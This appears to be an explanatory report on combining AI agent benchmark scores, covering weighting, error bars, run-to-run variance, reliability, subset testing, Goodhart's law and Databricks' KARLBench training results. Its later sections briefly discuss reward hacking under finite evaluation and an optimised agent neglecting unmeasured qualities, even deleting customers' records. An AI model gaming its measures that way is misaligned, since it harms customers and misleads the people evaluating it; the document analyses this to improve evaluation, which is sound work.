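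They argue that these failures are avoidable because real benchmarks do not produce every combination of rankings that Arrow's last condition allows. One pattern that prevents cycles is single-peakedness, where the models can be placed in a line, for example from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, 1,426 had this pattern in all 57 subjects. A builder can check for it before relying on majority comparisons. The ten untrained models on KARLBench produce no cycle, but in several pairs each model wins three of the six slices, so a majority rule leaves them tied.

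### The trade-off between diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem does not apply to averages of scores, which use the size of each lead as well as its direction. But averages have a related weakness, because a change that preserves the models' order on every slice can still change their overall order. Suppose that 70% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions became impossible and every model kept 30% of its score. GPT-5 would still lead that slice, but by 4.1 points instead of 13.7, and Sonnet 4.5 would win the macro-average by 52.2 to 52.1. The geometric mean would still rank GPT-5 higher, because multiplying every model's score on a slice by the same number cannot change the order of the geometric means.

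Zhang and Hardt measured the sensitivity of existing benchmarks, which is how far such irrelevant changes can move models in the ranking. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, among other changes. For benchmarks that use win rates, they added weaker models. Diversity is how much the ranking of the models differs from task to task, from 0 if the rankings are all the same to 1 if they are unrelated. KARLBench's six slices have a diversity of 0.34 for the ten untrained models.

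Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates, more diverse benchmarks tended to be less stable. None achieved a better trade-off than a straight line between two extremes. One extreme is a single task repeated many times, which is perfectly stable but has no diversity. The other is a set of random rankings, which is as diverse and as unstable as possible.

This pattern comes from 18 existing language and vision benchmarks, so other suites may not follow it. The researchers also looked for the most damaging changes they could find, so the rankings would usually move less in practice. The pattern arises because the weights hardly matter when the same agent leads on every slice, but when the leader changes from slice to slice, as it does with GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, the builder has to decide how much each slice counts. A suite with varied tasks is still worth building,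 but its total score needs more explanation than a uniform suite's.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index is a weighted mean whose weights its makers chose. Version 5.0.1 divides each category's 25% as follows:

| Category | Evaluation | Kind of work | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 91 | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 657 | 5% |
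| | GDP.pdf | Answers from long documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific command-line work | 70 | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics research problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 3,000 | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert-level questions | 1,000 | 10% |

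A micro-average would have given AA-Omniscience 58% of the weight. Under the chosen weights, one CritPt problem counts as much as 50 AA-Omniscience questions. The weight for AA-Omniscience is split into 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding wrong guesses, so a model can gain by admitting that it does not know.

AA-Briefcase needs an extra step because its result is an Elo rating, which is based on wins and losses against other models, as in chess. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect, so the conversion acts as another weight. The company freezes each model's rating when the model enters the index so that models added later don't change its total.

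Strength in one category can fully offset weakness in another, but in some of the evaluations, certain failures within a task can't be offset. AutomationBench-AA gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks a rule, such as changing a record it should have left alone, however much of the work it completed. FrontierCode gives no credit if the agent fails any essential check.

Models with similar totals can therefore have very different strengths. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, and Raschka lists its category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total but be a better choice for science and a much worse one for knowledge work.

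### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An average requires every model to have taken the same tests, which is rarely true over several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks. The method comes from school testing, where it allows comparisons between pupils who sat different exams. Its central formula is:

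expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4. As a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

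Unlike with an average, half marks on a hard benchmark are evidence of more ability under this method than half marks on an easy one, and a benchmark that is far too easy or too hard for two models does little to separate them. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. It also publishes a range for each model that, according to the statistical model, has a 90% probability of containing that AI model's ability.

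*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach, whose main assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. The researchers acknowledge that this is false but adopted it for simplicity. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores.

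Several Claude models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Comparing predicted and actual scores can reveal specialities like these that are lost in the single number.

A single number also summarizes agents' results on individual tasks less well than their scores on whole benchmarks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 67.1% of the variation in agents' benchmark scores but only 32.0% of the variation in their results on individual tasks. Some of that drop is expected, because chance affects the result on one task more than an average over many.

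A buyer cannot tell from an index value of 150 alone how often an agent will succeed at any task. Epoch AI calls such a value "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it into an expected score on each benchmark. The index works well for tracking progress over years. But a company that has run two agents on its own suite has no missing scores to fill in, and will learn more by comparing their slice scores.

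### What to publish beside a total

An evaluation report should show the slice scores and the number of questions behind each one next to the total, so that readers can apply different weights. It should also give the formula, including any baseline, lower limit or conversion of units. If the formula can give a few tasks most of the influence, Chen and colleagues recommend publishing each task's share of the score.

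All the slice scores in a total should come from one configuration of the agent. For the Claude and GPT models, *KARL* reports the best scores across low, medium and high reasoning effort. If Databricks chose the best setting separately for each slice, a model's total mixes settings, and a customer who used one setting for all six kinds of work might get worse results than the total suggests.

A total needs a version number, just as a single score does. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grading models and one of its tests in August, scores rose slightly even though the tested models had not changed.

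The builder should report the total with a margin of error, which depends on the number of tasks in each slice, and say how far the weights can change before the ranking changes. For example, GPT-5 leads Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5 points if all six kinds of work matter equally, but Sonnet 4.5 leads if complete lists make up more than about 27% of the work.

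## How many tasks each slice needs

A slice score is an estimate, because a different set of equally good questions would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies between such sets. About 95% of the time, a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score should contain the agent's true average over all the questions the builder might have asked.

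### The error of a slice and of the total

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. Suppose an agent's scores on single questions have variance V. The sum of n independent scores then has variance n × V. Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves V ÷ n. The standard error is the square root:

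standard error = √(V ÷ n)

If every answer is either right or wrong and the average score is p, V equals p(1 − p). With partial credit, V is no larger for the same p. A score between 0 and 1 is never less than its square, so the average of the squared scores is at most p. V is that average minus p², so it is at most p − p² = p(1 − p).

For a macro-average of m slices with independent questions, the slice variances add up and the sum is divided by m²:

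standard error of the total = √(SE₁² + … + SEₘ²) ÷ m

The table applies both formulas to KARLBench, using a mid-range score for each slice.

| Slice | Questions | Score | Standard error, at most | Share of the total's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 230 | 60 | 3.2 | 10% |
| TREC-Biogen | 65 | 70 | 5.7 | 30% |
| FreshStack | 203 | 55 | 3.5 | 11% |
| FinanceBench | 150 | 76 | 3.5 | 11% |
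| QAMPARI | 1,000 | 47 | 1.6 | 2% |
| PMBench | 57 | 35 | 6.3 | 36% |

The total's standard error is at most about 1.7 points, so its 95% margin of error is at most about 3.4 points either way. TREC-Biogen and PMBench together have only 122 of the 1,705 questions but contribute about two thirds of the variance. Each slice counts for a sixth of the total, so a six-point error on PMBench moves the total by one point, however precise the other slices are.

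Expanding QAMPARI to 10,000 questions would therefore lower the total's standard error only from 1.74 to 1.73 points. Adding 100 questions to each of the two smallest slices would lower it to 1.34. If Databricks had divided the same 1,705 questions equally among the six slices, the standard error would be 1.15.

These figures are upper limits because four of the slices give partial credit. If half the TREC-Biogen answers contained 50% of the nuggets and the other half 90%, the slice score would still be 70, but its standard error would be 2.5 points instead of 5.7. If partial credit halved the variance on all four slices, the total's standard error would be about 1.35 points, and the two smallest slices would account for 55% of its variance.

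### Detecting a three-point difference

When two systems answer different questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of the two scores' variances. By this formula, GPT-5's 1.5-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 on KARLBench has a standard error of up to 2.4 points, so the lead could easily be chance. GPT-5's 22.5-point lead over Claude Haiku 4.5 on constraint search is five times its standard error.

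To plan a test, a builder has to decide how small a difference it should detect and how reliably. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. By the usual 5% standard, a measured difference counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. At scores near 75%, each system's variance per question is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. The number of questions needed to detect a difference of three points is then:

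n = 2.80² × (0.1875 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,270

Each system would have to answer about 3,300 questions, which is 22 times as many as FinanceBench has.

Giving both systems the same questions reduces this number. The tester subtracts one system's score from the other's on each question, so a question that is hard for both no longer favours either. With right-or-wrong answers, the variance of these differences is the share of questions on which exactly one system is right, minus the square of the average difference. For two unrelated systems that each score 75%, exactly one would be right on 37.5% of questions, and using the same questions would bring almost no benefit. For two versions of the same agent, that share might be only 10%, and about 860 questions would be enough.

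Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually close to p(1 − p), or half the unpaired figure. This rule of thumb gives the following numbers of questions for scores near 75% and 80% power:

| Difference to detect | Different questions, per system | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 290 | 150 |
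| 5 points | 1,180 | 590 |
| 3 points | 3,270 | 1,640 |

FinanceBench is therefore just large enough to detect a ten-point difference between two agents that answer the same questions. Readers can make paired comparisons only if the builder publishes the result for every question.

In a similar example, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference requires 969 questions, assuming that scores do not vary between runs and that the two models' question scores have a correlation of 0.5. Miller uses a variance of 1/9, but these assumptions give 1/12, which reduces the requirement to about 730 questions. Miller's advice that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions is still reasonable, since agents do vary between runs.

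These numbers apply to one comparison planned in advance. Picking the best of many candidates, or checking six slices at once, makes it more likely that a chance difference will look real.

### Questions that belong together

The formulas assume independent questions, but builders often write several about the same document. An agent that can't find a company's annual report will fail every question about it. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlations between questions in the same group. If every group has g questions and any two questions in a group have correlation r, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (g − 1) × r.

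Suppose a 150-question finance slice had three questions on each of 50 reports, with a correlation of 0.5 between scores on questions about the same report. The variance would double, the standard error would rise from 3.5 to 4.9 points, and the slice would be only as informative as 75 independent questions. On real tests, Miller found that clustering tripled the standard error for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and nearly doubled it for MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages. For RACE-H, another reading test, clustering increased it by 10%.

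The grader and the wording of the prompt can also add variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The true standard errors would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

### Variation between runs

An agent may also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. If it attempts each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score is:

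variance = (variation between questions + variation between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

Running each question more times reduces only the second part. Miller gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. If PMBench's 57 questions were spread the same way, running each five times would take 285 attempts and give about as much precision as running 122 different questions once. Adding questions is better than repeating them unless writing a question costs much more than running it.

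In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the variation between runs on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran every combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperatures (settings that control how randomly a model chooses its next word) ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs with the same setup ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points.

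Runs differed even with the temperature set to zero, which in theory should make them identical. Rounding in the computer's calculations was part of the cause. In one case, two attempts by the same model were identical for the first 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the problem.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement typically takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement about 36. These run counts apply only to comparisons on the same 500 tasks. One of their agents averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The total variance of a single run's score is p(1 − p) ÷ n, where p is the average score and n is the number of tasks. Subtracting the variance between runs leaves a standard error of about 1.5 points from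 the choice of tasks, which more runs would not reduce.

Repeated runs help most in paired comparisons of similar models, because pairing has already removed much of the variation between questions. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. Without pairing, two models have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this to about 8 points, and averaging many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

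### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two agents can both average 70% when one always solves the same 70% of tasks and fails the rest, while the other has a 70% chance of solving each task. Given five tries at each task, the first agent would still solve 70% of them, but the second would solve about 99.8% at least once and only about 17% all five times.

Researchers write the probability of at least one success in k tries as pass@k, and the probability of k successes in a row as pass^k. If an agent has made m attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimates are:

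pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. For example, a task with seven successes in ten attempts has a pass^5 of 21 ÷ 252, or about 8%.

The programming agent that averaged 34.4% solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five tries and 15.5% in all five. A stronger agent, which averaged 63.5%, solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% in all five. The at-least-once rate is relevant when something, such as a set of software tests, can pick out the successful attempt. A customer who asks for a refund usually gets one attempt, and a company that handles thousands of similar requests needs the agent to get them right every time.

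*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. It calculated outcome consistency for each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The overall reliability score also covers how well an agent handles reworded requests and technical faults, and whether its stated confidence matches its results.

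Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the structure of the airline tasks makes consistent behaviour easier, but acknowledge that task difficulty or the way they ran the tests may also explain the difference between the two benchmarks.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes reliability as "highly task-type dependent". OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a consistency of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. These figures also reflect how similar the agent's steps and costs were from run to run. An agent that handles bookings consistently may not be as consistent at open-ended research, so a company should repeat runs on every slice.

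Accuracy is also a poor guide to consistency. On Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* page, an agent with 74.7% accuracy had an outcome consistency of 0.64, while one with 20.0% accuracy had 0.72, because an agent that fails the same tasks every time counts as consistent. Consistency is therefore useful only alongside accuracy. The airline results cover only 26 tasks, and the researchers used one harness per benchmark, so small differences between models mean little.

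### Running fewer tasks

Larger slices and repeated runs are expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of roughly $800 for running one agent once on a set of HAL benchmarks, and tests whether a subset of the tasks would be enough. The study covers eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations.

Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, because a task that all or none of the agents solve can't distinguish between them. This filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven of the eight benchmarks. The other, SciCode, had only four tasks in the 30% to 70% range, too few for the method to work.

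With the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation between the subset and the full benchmark stayed between 0.90 and 0.96, even for new agents and unfamiliar harnesses. Predictions of the full score were much less reliable, explaining 90% of the variation in scores in the easiest test and 54% in the hardest. On one web-browsing benchmark with an unfamiliar harness, the predictions were less accurate than giving every agent the average score, although the rank correlation was still above 0.90.

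For example, suppose that every earlier agent solves the same 40 of 100 tasks, none solves another 20, and the remaining 40 make up the subset. An agent that solves 28 tasks in the subset has a full score of 68, and one that solves 20 has a full score of 60. The subset ranks them correctly, and adding 40 to each agent's subset score gives its full score. A new agent then solves the same 40 tasks as the others, 26 in the subset, and 10 of the 20 that no earlier agent solved. Its full score is 76, but the subset predicts 66 and ranks it below the first agent.

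Ndzomga therefore recommends running the full benchmark after a large jump in capability and whenever the absolute score matters. A company that requires a score of 80% for release needs the full slice, while one that compares similar agents every week can often use a subset. The method requires full results from at least five to ten earlier agents.

Choosing tasks at random is simpler but riskier for small benchmarks. For CORE-Bench, random subsets of about 14 of the 45 tasks gave rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.91, depending on the draw. Databricks used a calibrated subset of 230 of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, and scores on it were within a point of scores on the full set. Scores on a random subset of that size would typically be off by nearly three points.

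Randomly sampling a large slice can still be a good way to save money. Randomly drawing 250 of QAMPARI's 1,000 questions would cut KARLBench's question count by 44% and raise the standard error of the total score only from 1.74 to 1.80 points. Unlike a difficulty filter, it would also leave the expected score unchanged. QAMPARI's own standard error would double to 3.2 points, so a company that mainly needs complete lists should keep all 1,000 questions.

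## Why optimising an average favours the cheapest slice

In a macro-average, a point gained on one slice counts as much as a point gained on any other, but some slices take much less work to improve. A developer may therefore raise an agent's score by three points on work that customers rarely need. More questions and repeated runs can establish that the score really rose, but not whether the rise was useful.

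### Where a developer's effort goes

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of effort, which could be staff time, computing power or money. The number of points that one more unit of effort adds to a slice is that slice's marginal return. The effect on the total is:

gain in the total = weight of the slice × marginal return

A developer who wants the highest total will put each unit of effort wherever this product is largest. For example, a suite might have two equally weighted slices. Each unit of effort adds 4 points to slice A, finding figures in company filings, and 1 point to slice B, answering questions from untidy customer notes. The developer has five units of effort, and customers use the agent for A 10% of the time and for B 90% of the time.

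| Effort | Slice A | Slice B | Suite score | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | +20 | 0 | +10 | +2 |
| All on B | 0 | +5 | +2.5 | +4.5 |

The last column weights each slice by how much customers use it. A developer who follows the suite score will choose A, and customers will get less than half the improvement they could have had. The 20-point gain on A is genuine and involves no cheating, but the developer chooses A only because the suite weights the slices equally. With weights of 10% for A and 90% for B, a unit spent on A would add 0.4 points to the total and a unit spent on B would add 0.9, so the developer would choose B.

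A developer who cares about customers as well as the score may still make the same choice. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent whose priorities are a mixture of the measured weights and the true ones. If the developer's priorities are such a mixture, all the effort goes to A as long as the suite's weights make up more than a quarter of the mixture.

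The slice that takes the least work to improve may simply be the smallest. Fixing one failed PMBench question raises the KARLBench total about 17 times as much as fixing one failed QAMPARI question, so a team that fixes questions one at a time will start with PMBench if the fixes take equal work.

A geometric mean also favours A if A starts at 80 and B at 40, because a unit of effort then raises A's score by 5% and B's by 2.5%. Scoring the suite by its lowest slice would direct all the effort to B, but only because B's score is lower. If A's were lower, the effort would go to A, however little customers used it.

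Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, estimated how much the cost of improvement varies between questions. They took a family of small language models that had received different amounts of training, measured how the probability of a correct answer rose with each kind of training, and converted the training into dollars. A 10% improvement cost $385 for a question at the tenth percentile of cost, $4,200 at the median and about $37,000 at the ninetieth. These were multiple-choice questions, not agent tasks, and the estimates for single questions are rough. A question ranked 1,489th by cost could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 194th to 13,373rd. The study's model predicts that laboratories will move their effort towards the cheap questions, but the study did not observe any laboratory doing so.

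### Diminishing returns, transfer and interference

The example assumes that every unit of effort on A is equally productive. In practice, the easy improvements usually come first. Suppose that the first unit on A adds 4 points, the second 2, the third 1, and so on, while B still gains 1 point per unit. Of five units, the developer will spend the first two on A and the last two on B. The third can go to either slice, because the suite score rises by 4.5 points in total both ways. But performance in real use improves by 3.3 points if that unit goes to B and by only 2.5 if it goes to A. Diminishing returns spread the effort across both slices, but they don't make the split match what customers need.

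Work on one slice can also change the score on another. It may help, for example if practice at finding figures makes the agent better at searching notes (transfer), or it may do damage, for example if the agent learns to stop at the first plausible document (interference). The next table returns to constant returns and puts all five units into A:

| Change in B per unit spent on A | Slice A | Slice B | Suite score | Real use |
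|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | +20 | +3 | +11.5 | +4.7 |
| 0 | +20 | 0 | +10 | +2 |
| −0.5 | +20 | −2.5 | +8.75 | −0.25 |

If gains on A transfer well enough to other tasks, working on A helps customers more than working on B directly, which would improve real use by 4.5 points. If work on A interferes with other tasks, customers end up slightly worse off even though the suite score rises by almost nine points. Judged by the suite score, the work looks successful in all three cases.

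### Paying for only some of the work

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They model a worker who divides effort between several tasks and an employer who pays a fixed wage plus a rate for measured results. The worker puts more effort into a task until the extra pay only just makes up for the extra burden. When the tasks compete for the same time, a higher rate for one draws effort away from the others. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

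Suppose the tests capture basic skills perfectly and higher-order thinking not at all. The model's best pay rate for basic skills is then:

rate = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more work on basic skills and on thinking skills. C₁₂ is how much a little more work on basic skills raises the cost of further work on thinking skills, and C₂₂ is how much a little more work on thinking skills raises its own cost. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, the reward rate for basic skills should be 0.5 instead of 1. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, the ratio is negative, and a ratio of −0.5 gives a rate of 1.5. The right reward for a measured task therefore depends on how work on it affects the unmeasured ones.

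A homeowner can tell whether a builder finishes on time but may find it hard to measure attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed fee is then better than a bonus for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind risk. The proof assumes that the builder can move effort freely between punctuality and detail, that the job is worthless without any attention to detail, and that the builder will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. An engineering team might work reasonably hard without a bonus, but a training algorithm changes the model only in response to the reward, so the result is a better argument against tying a team's bonuses to a narrow suite than against reinforcement learning.

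They also recommend putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, so that strong incentives for the first do not draw effort from the second. A company could similarly give work on untidy notes its own team and budget.

Haupt and colleagues apply the same theory to the choice of weights. For a slice that improves independently of the others, their formula is:

best weight = importance × x ÷ (x + r × s)

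Here x is how easily the slice improves, s is the variance of its score due to chance, and r is how much the laboratory dislikes risk. If the score has no noise or the laboratory does not mind risk, the best weight is the slice's importance. If r × s is 1, a slice with an x of 4 should get 80% of its importance and one with an x of 1 should get 50%. The model cuts the weight more for slices that are hard to improve, rather than raising it to compensate, because weight on a noisy slice exposes the laboratory to the same risk however hard the slice is to improve, but brings less improvement if it is hard. The model assumes a single laboratory and a known importance for each slice, which a suite builder rarely has.

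### When the measure leaves something out

Slice B was at least part of the suite, whereas a quality that no slice tests has a weight of zero, so a developer who follows the score has no reason to work on it. Wang and Huang prove that an optimised agent puts less than the ideal effort into unmeasured qualities, assuming that the budget is fixed and that each quality improves only through effort devoted to it. They acknowledge that the effect is weaker when work on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one.

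*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when neglecting unmeasured qualities becomes harmful. In its example, a recommendation system has four qualities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety of content and community well-being. The system's value is the sum of the four, but limited space and attention mean that the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If each quality starts at 5, the total value is 20. Maximising the sum of revenue and engagement alone raises each of them to about 7.1 and reduces the other two qualities to zero. The measured sum rises from 10 to 14.1, but the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

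Their main theorem is that optimising an incomplete measure for long enough can make people worse off by any amount. It assumes that improving one quality eventually worsens others, that these trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile, and that at least one omitted quality can fall far enough to cause that much harm. A slice score can't fall below zero, so the measured loss on a slice is limited, but an agent that deletes customers' records may do much more damage than any score can show.

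A partial measure can still be useful for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small steps improve the total value if the measure includes the qualities that currently add the most value for the resources they use. This assumes that the system takes resources from the omitted qualities only when it can use them to raise the measured ones. The builder then has to change the measure as priorities change, or stop optimising. For a suite, this would mean reviewing the slices and weights after each round of improvement.

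### What schools add to the theory

Each slice also covers only a small part of its subject. A finance slice might include questions on operating income and profit margins but none on leases or pensions. Koretz explained in Education Week that any test is a small sample of a large subject, much as a poll samples voters. The gaps do little harm until people have a reason to focus on the sampled part.

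Suppose finance work involves ten equally important kinds of calculation and the slice tests four of them. Training that adds 10 points to each of those four and nothing to the other six raises the slice score by 10 points but the agent's ability in finance by only 4. The other 6 points are score inflation, even though every question is relevant and every grade is correct. This is why Koretz (2005) argues, in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, that matching a test to the curriculum does not protect it from inflation.

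Teachers can shift time between subjects or within one. Brookings' *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools* reports evidence of both, along with coaching and cheating. Predictable tests make the shift easier. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, describe a comparison of 138 pairs of US state standards and tests, which found that some required content went untested year after year. Formal penalties may not be necessary. Koretz told the education magazine Tes that it is enough for teachers to think test scores are what will matter. By analogy, a public leaderboard might pressure developers without any contract or release rule.

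Phelps (2017) disputes this account in *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, rejecting the belief that high stakes cause teaching to the test and so inflate scores. But the theory predicts inflation when people can raise the score without improving equally in the rest of the subject, so it does not require every high-stakes test to produce inflation.

Evidence that a test was valid before anyone had a reason to raise the score may therefore not apply afterwards. In *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) call traditional validation methods inadequate for this reason and propose judging the gains themselves. For example, a suite builder might show that, among agents not trained on the suite, those with higher scores serve customers better. This would not show that training agents to score higher will improve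 the service.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Shifting effort is only one way a measure can lose its value. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these failures into four forms, which often occur together.

In the **regressional** case, choosing the highest score also selects for good luck, for example when a team keeps the best of twenty prompts. This happens with any imperfect measure, but the harm depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that optimisation is more likely to harm the real goal when the gap between measure and goal is occasionally very large. A grader that is often wrong by a point may therefore be less dangerous than one that occasionally gives full marks to a worthless report.

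The **extremal** form of Goodhart's law occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary agents breaks down for extreme ones. Agents that make ten searches may write better reports than agents that make three. If a developer then rewards searching, the agent may make hundreds of searches and lose the useful evidence among irrelevant pages. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to extrapolating beyond the data, and describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional form because behaviour can change sharply.

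The problem is causal when a developer changes a measure without changing what made it a good predictor. Agents that research a question thoroughly tend to cite more documents, so the number of citations may predict the quality of a report. Telling an agent to add citations will raise that number but may not improve the research.

In the **adversarial** case, someone with different goals responds to the measure. If a buyer announces it will choose the agent with the highest FinanceBench score, a supplier can train on the 150 public questions. Manheim and Garrabrant call a response to an incentive a cobra effect, after the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. A developer who works on slice A because the company rewards the average also fits this description, even without intending to deceive.

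*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional form does not seem to be what the original law described. Distinguishing the two still helps in choosing a remedy, because adding questions to a slice reduces the role of luck but does not help if the supplier also has the answers to the new questions.

### When slices share skills

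Optimising an average can also lead a developer to the work that helps customers most. In the earlier example of two slices with constant returns, if the developer could instead improve the agent's general search skills, each unit might add 3 points to A and 2 to B. That would raise the suite score by 2.5 points per unit, compared with 2 for work on A alone. Five units would raise the suite score by 12.5 points and performance in real use by 10.5, which is far more than specialised work on either slice would add.

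A broad suite makes general improvements more attractive. With six equally weighted slices, raising every slice by one point adds as much to the total as raising a single slice by six. A trick that works on only one kind of question has to take very little effort to compete. But general improvements have diminishing returns too, and once they become hard to make, the developer may go back to the tricks.

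Theory cannot determine which case applies to a particular agent. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* models shared skills with a matrix that records how much the same work improves each pair of test items, but it does not estimate the whole matrix. Correlations between untrained models are not a substitute. When Databricks trained on report synthesis alone, the score on constraint search did not rise, even though the two slices were positively correlated. A developer has to measure every slice before and after working on one to find out whether that work helps or harms the others.

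## What training on one slice does to the rest of the suite

Databricks used KARLBench to test whether training on one kind of search improves the others. It trained three versions of the open model GLM 4.5 Air, one on report synthesis, one on constraint search and one on both, and scored each on all six slices. All three had higher total scores than the original model, but most of each gain came from the slices used in training.

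### How the training worked

Databricks trained the model on questions that the model wrote. For report synthesis, the model read four example questions, searched the collection of medical abstracts for up to fifty steps and proposed eight new questions, each with nuggets and supporting documents. A filter then removed copies and paraphrases of the evaluation questions. For example, it dropped a question about the risk factors for muscle damage from statins because an evaluation question was almost the same.

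The model attempted each remaining question eight times, and Databricks kept the questions on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. In simplified form, Databricks' training method sets this target for each attempt:

new probability ÷ old probability = e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ average of e^(reward ÷ β) over the eight attempts

A larger β keeps the model closer to its old behaviour. Suppose β is 1, two attempts succeed with a reward of 1, and six fail with a reward of 0. The average of exp(reward/β) is then 1.43, so the target multiplies the probability of attempts like the successful ones by 1.9 and that of the others by 0.7. The success rate would rise from 25% to 48%. If all eight attempts at a question earn the same reward, the multiplier is 1 and the model learns nothing, which is why Databricks removed such questions.

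An attempt at a report includes every search query, every summary of earlier results and the decision to stop. Training on reports therefore changes how the agent searches, summarizes and stops on other tasks too, which can improve or worsen its results there.

Databricks repeated the procedure with the improved model, for three rounds with the TREC-Biogen model and two with the mixed model. It balanced the mixed model's two tasks by amount of text. Constraint-search attempts are much longer, so the first round had 1,218 constraint-search questions and 6,270 report questions.

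### The scores with and without the trained slices

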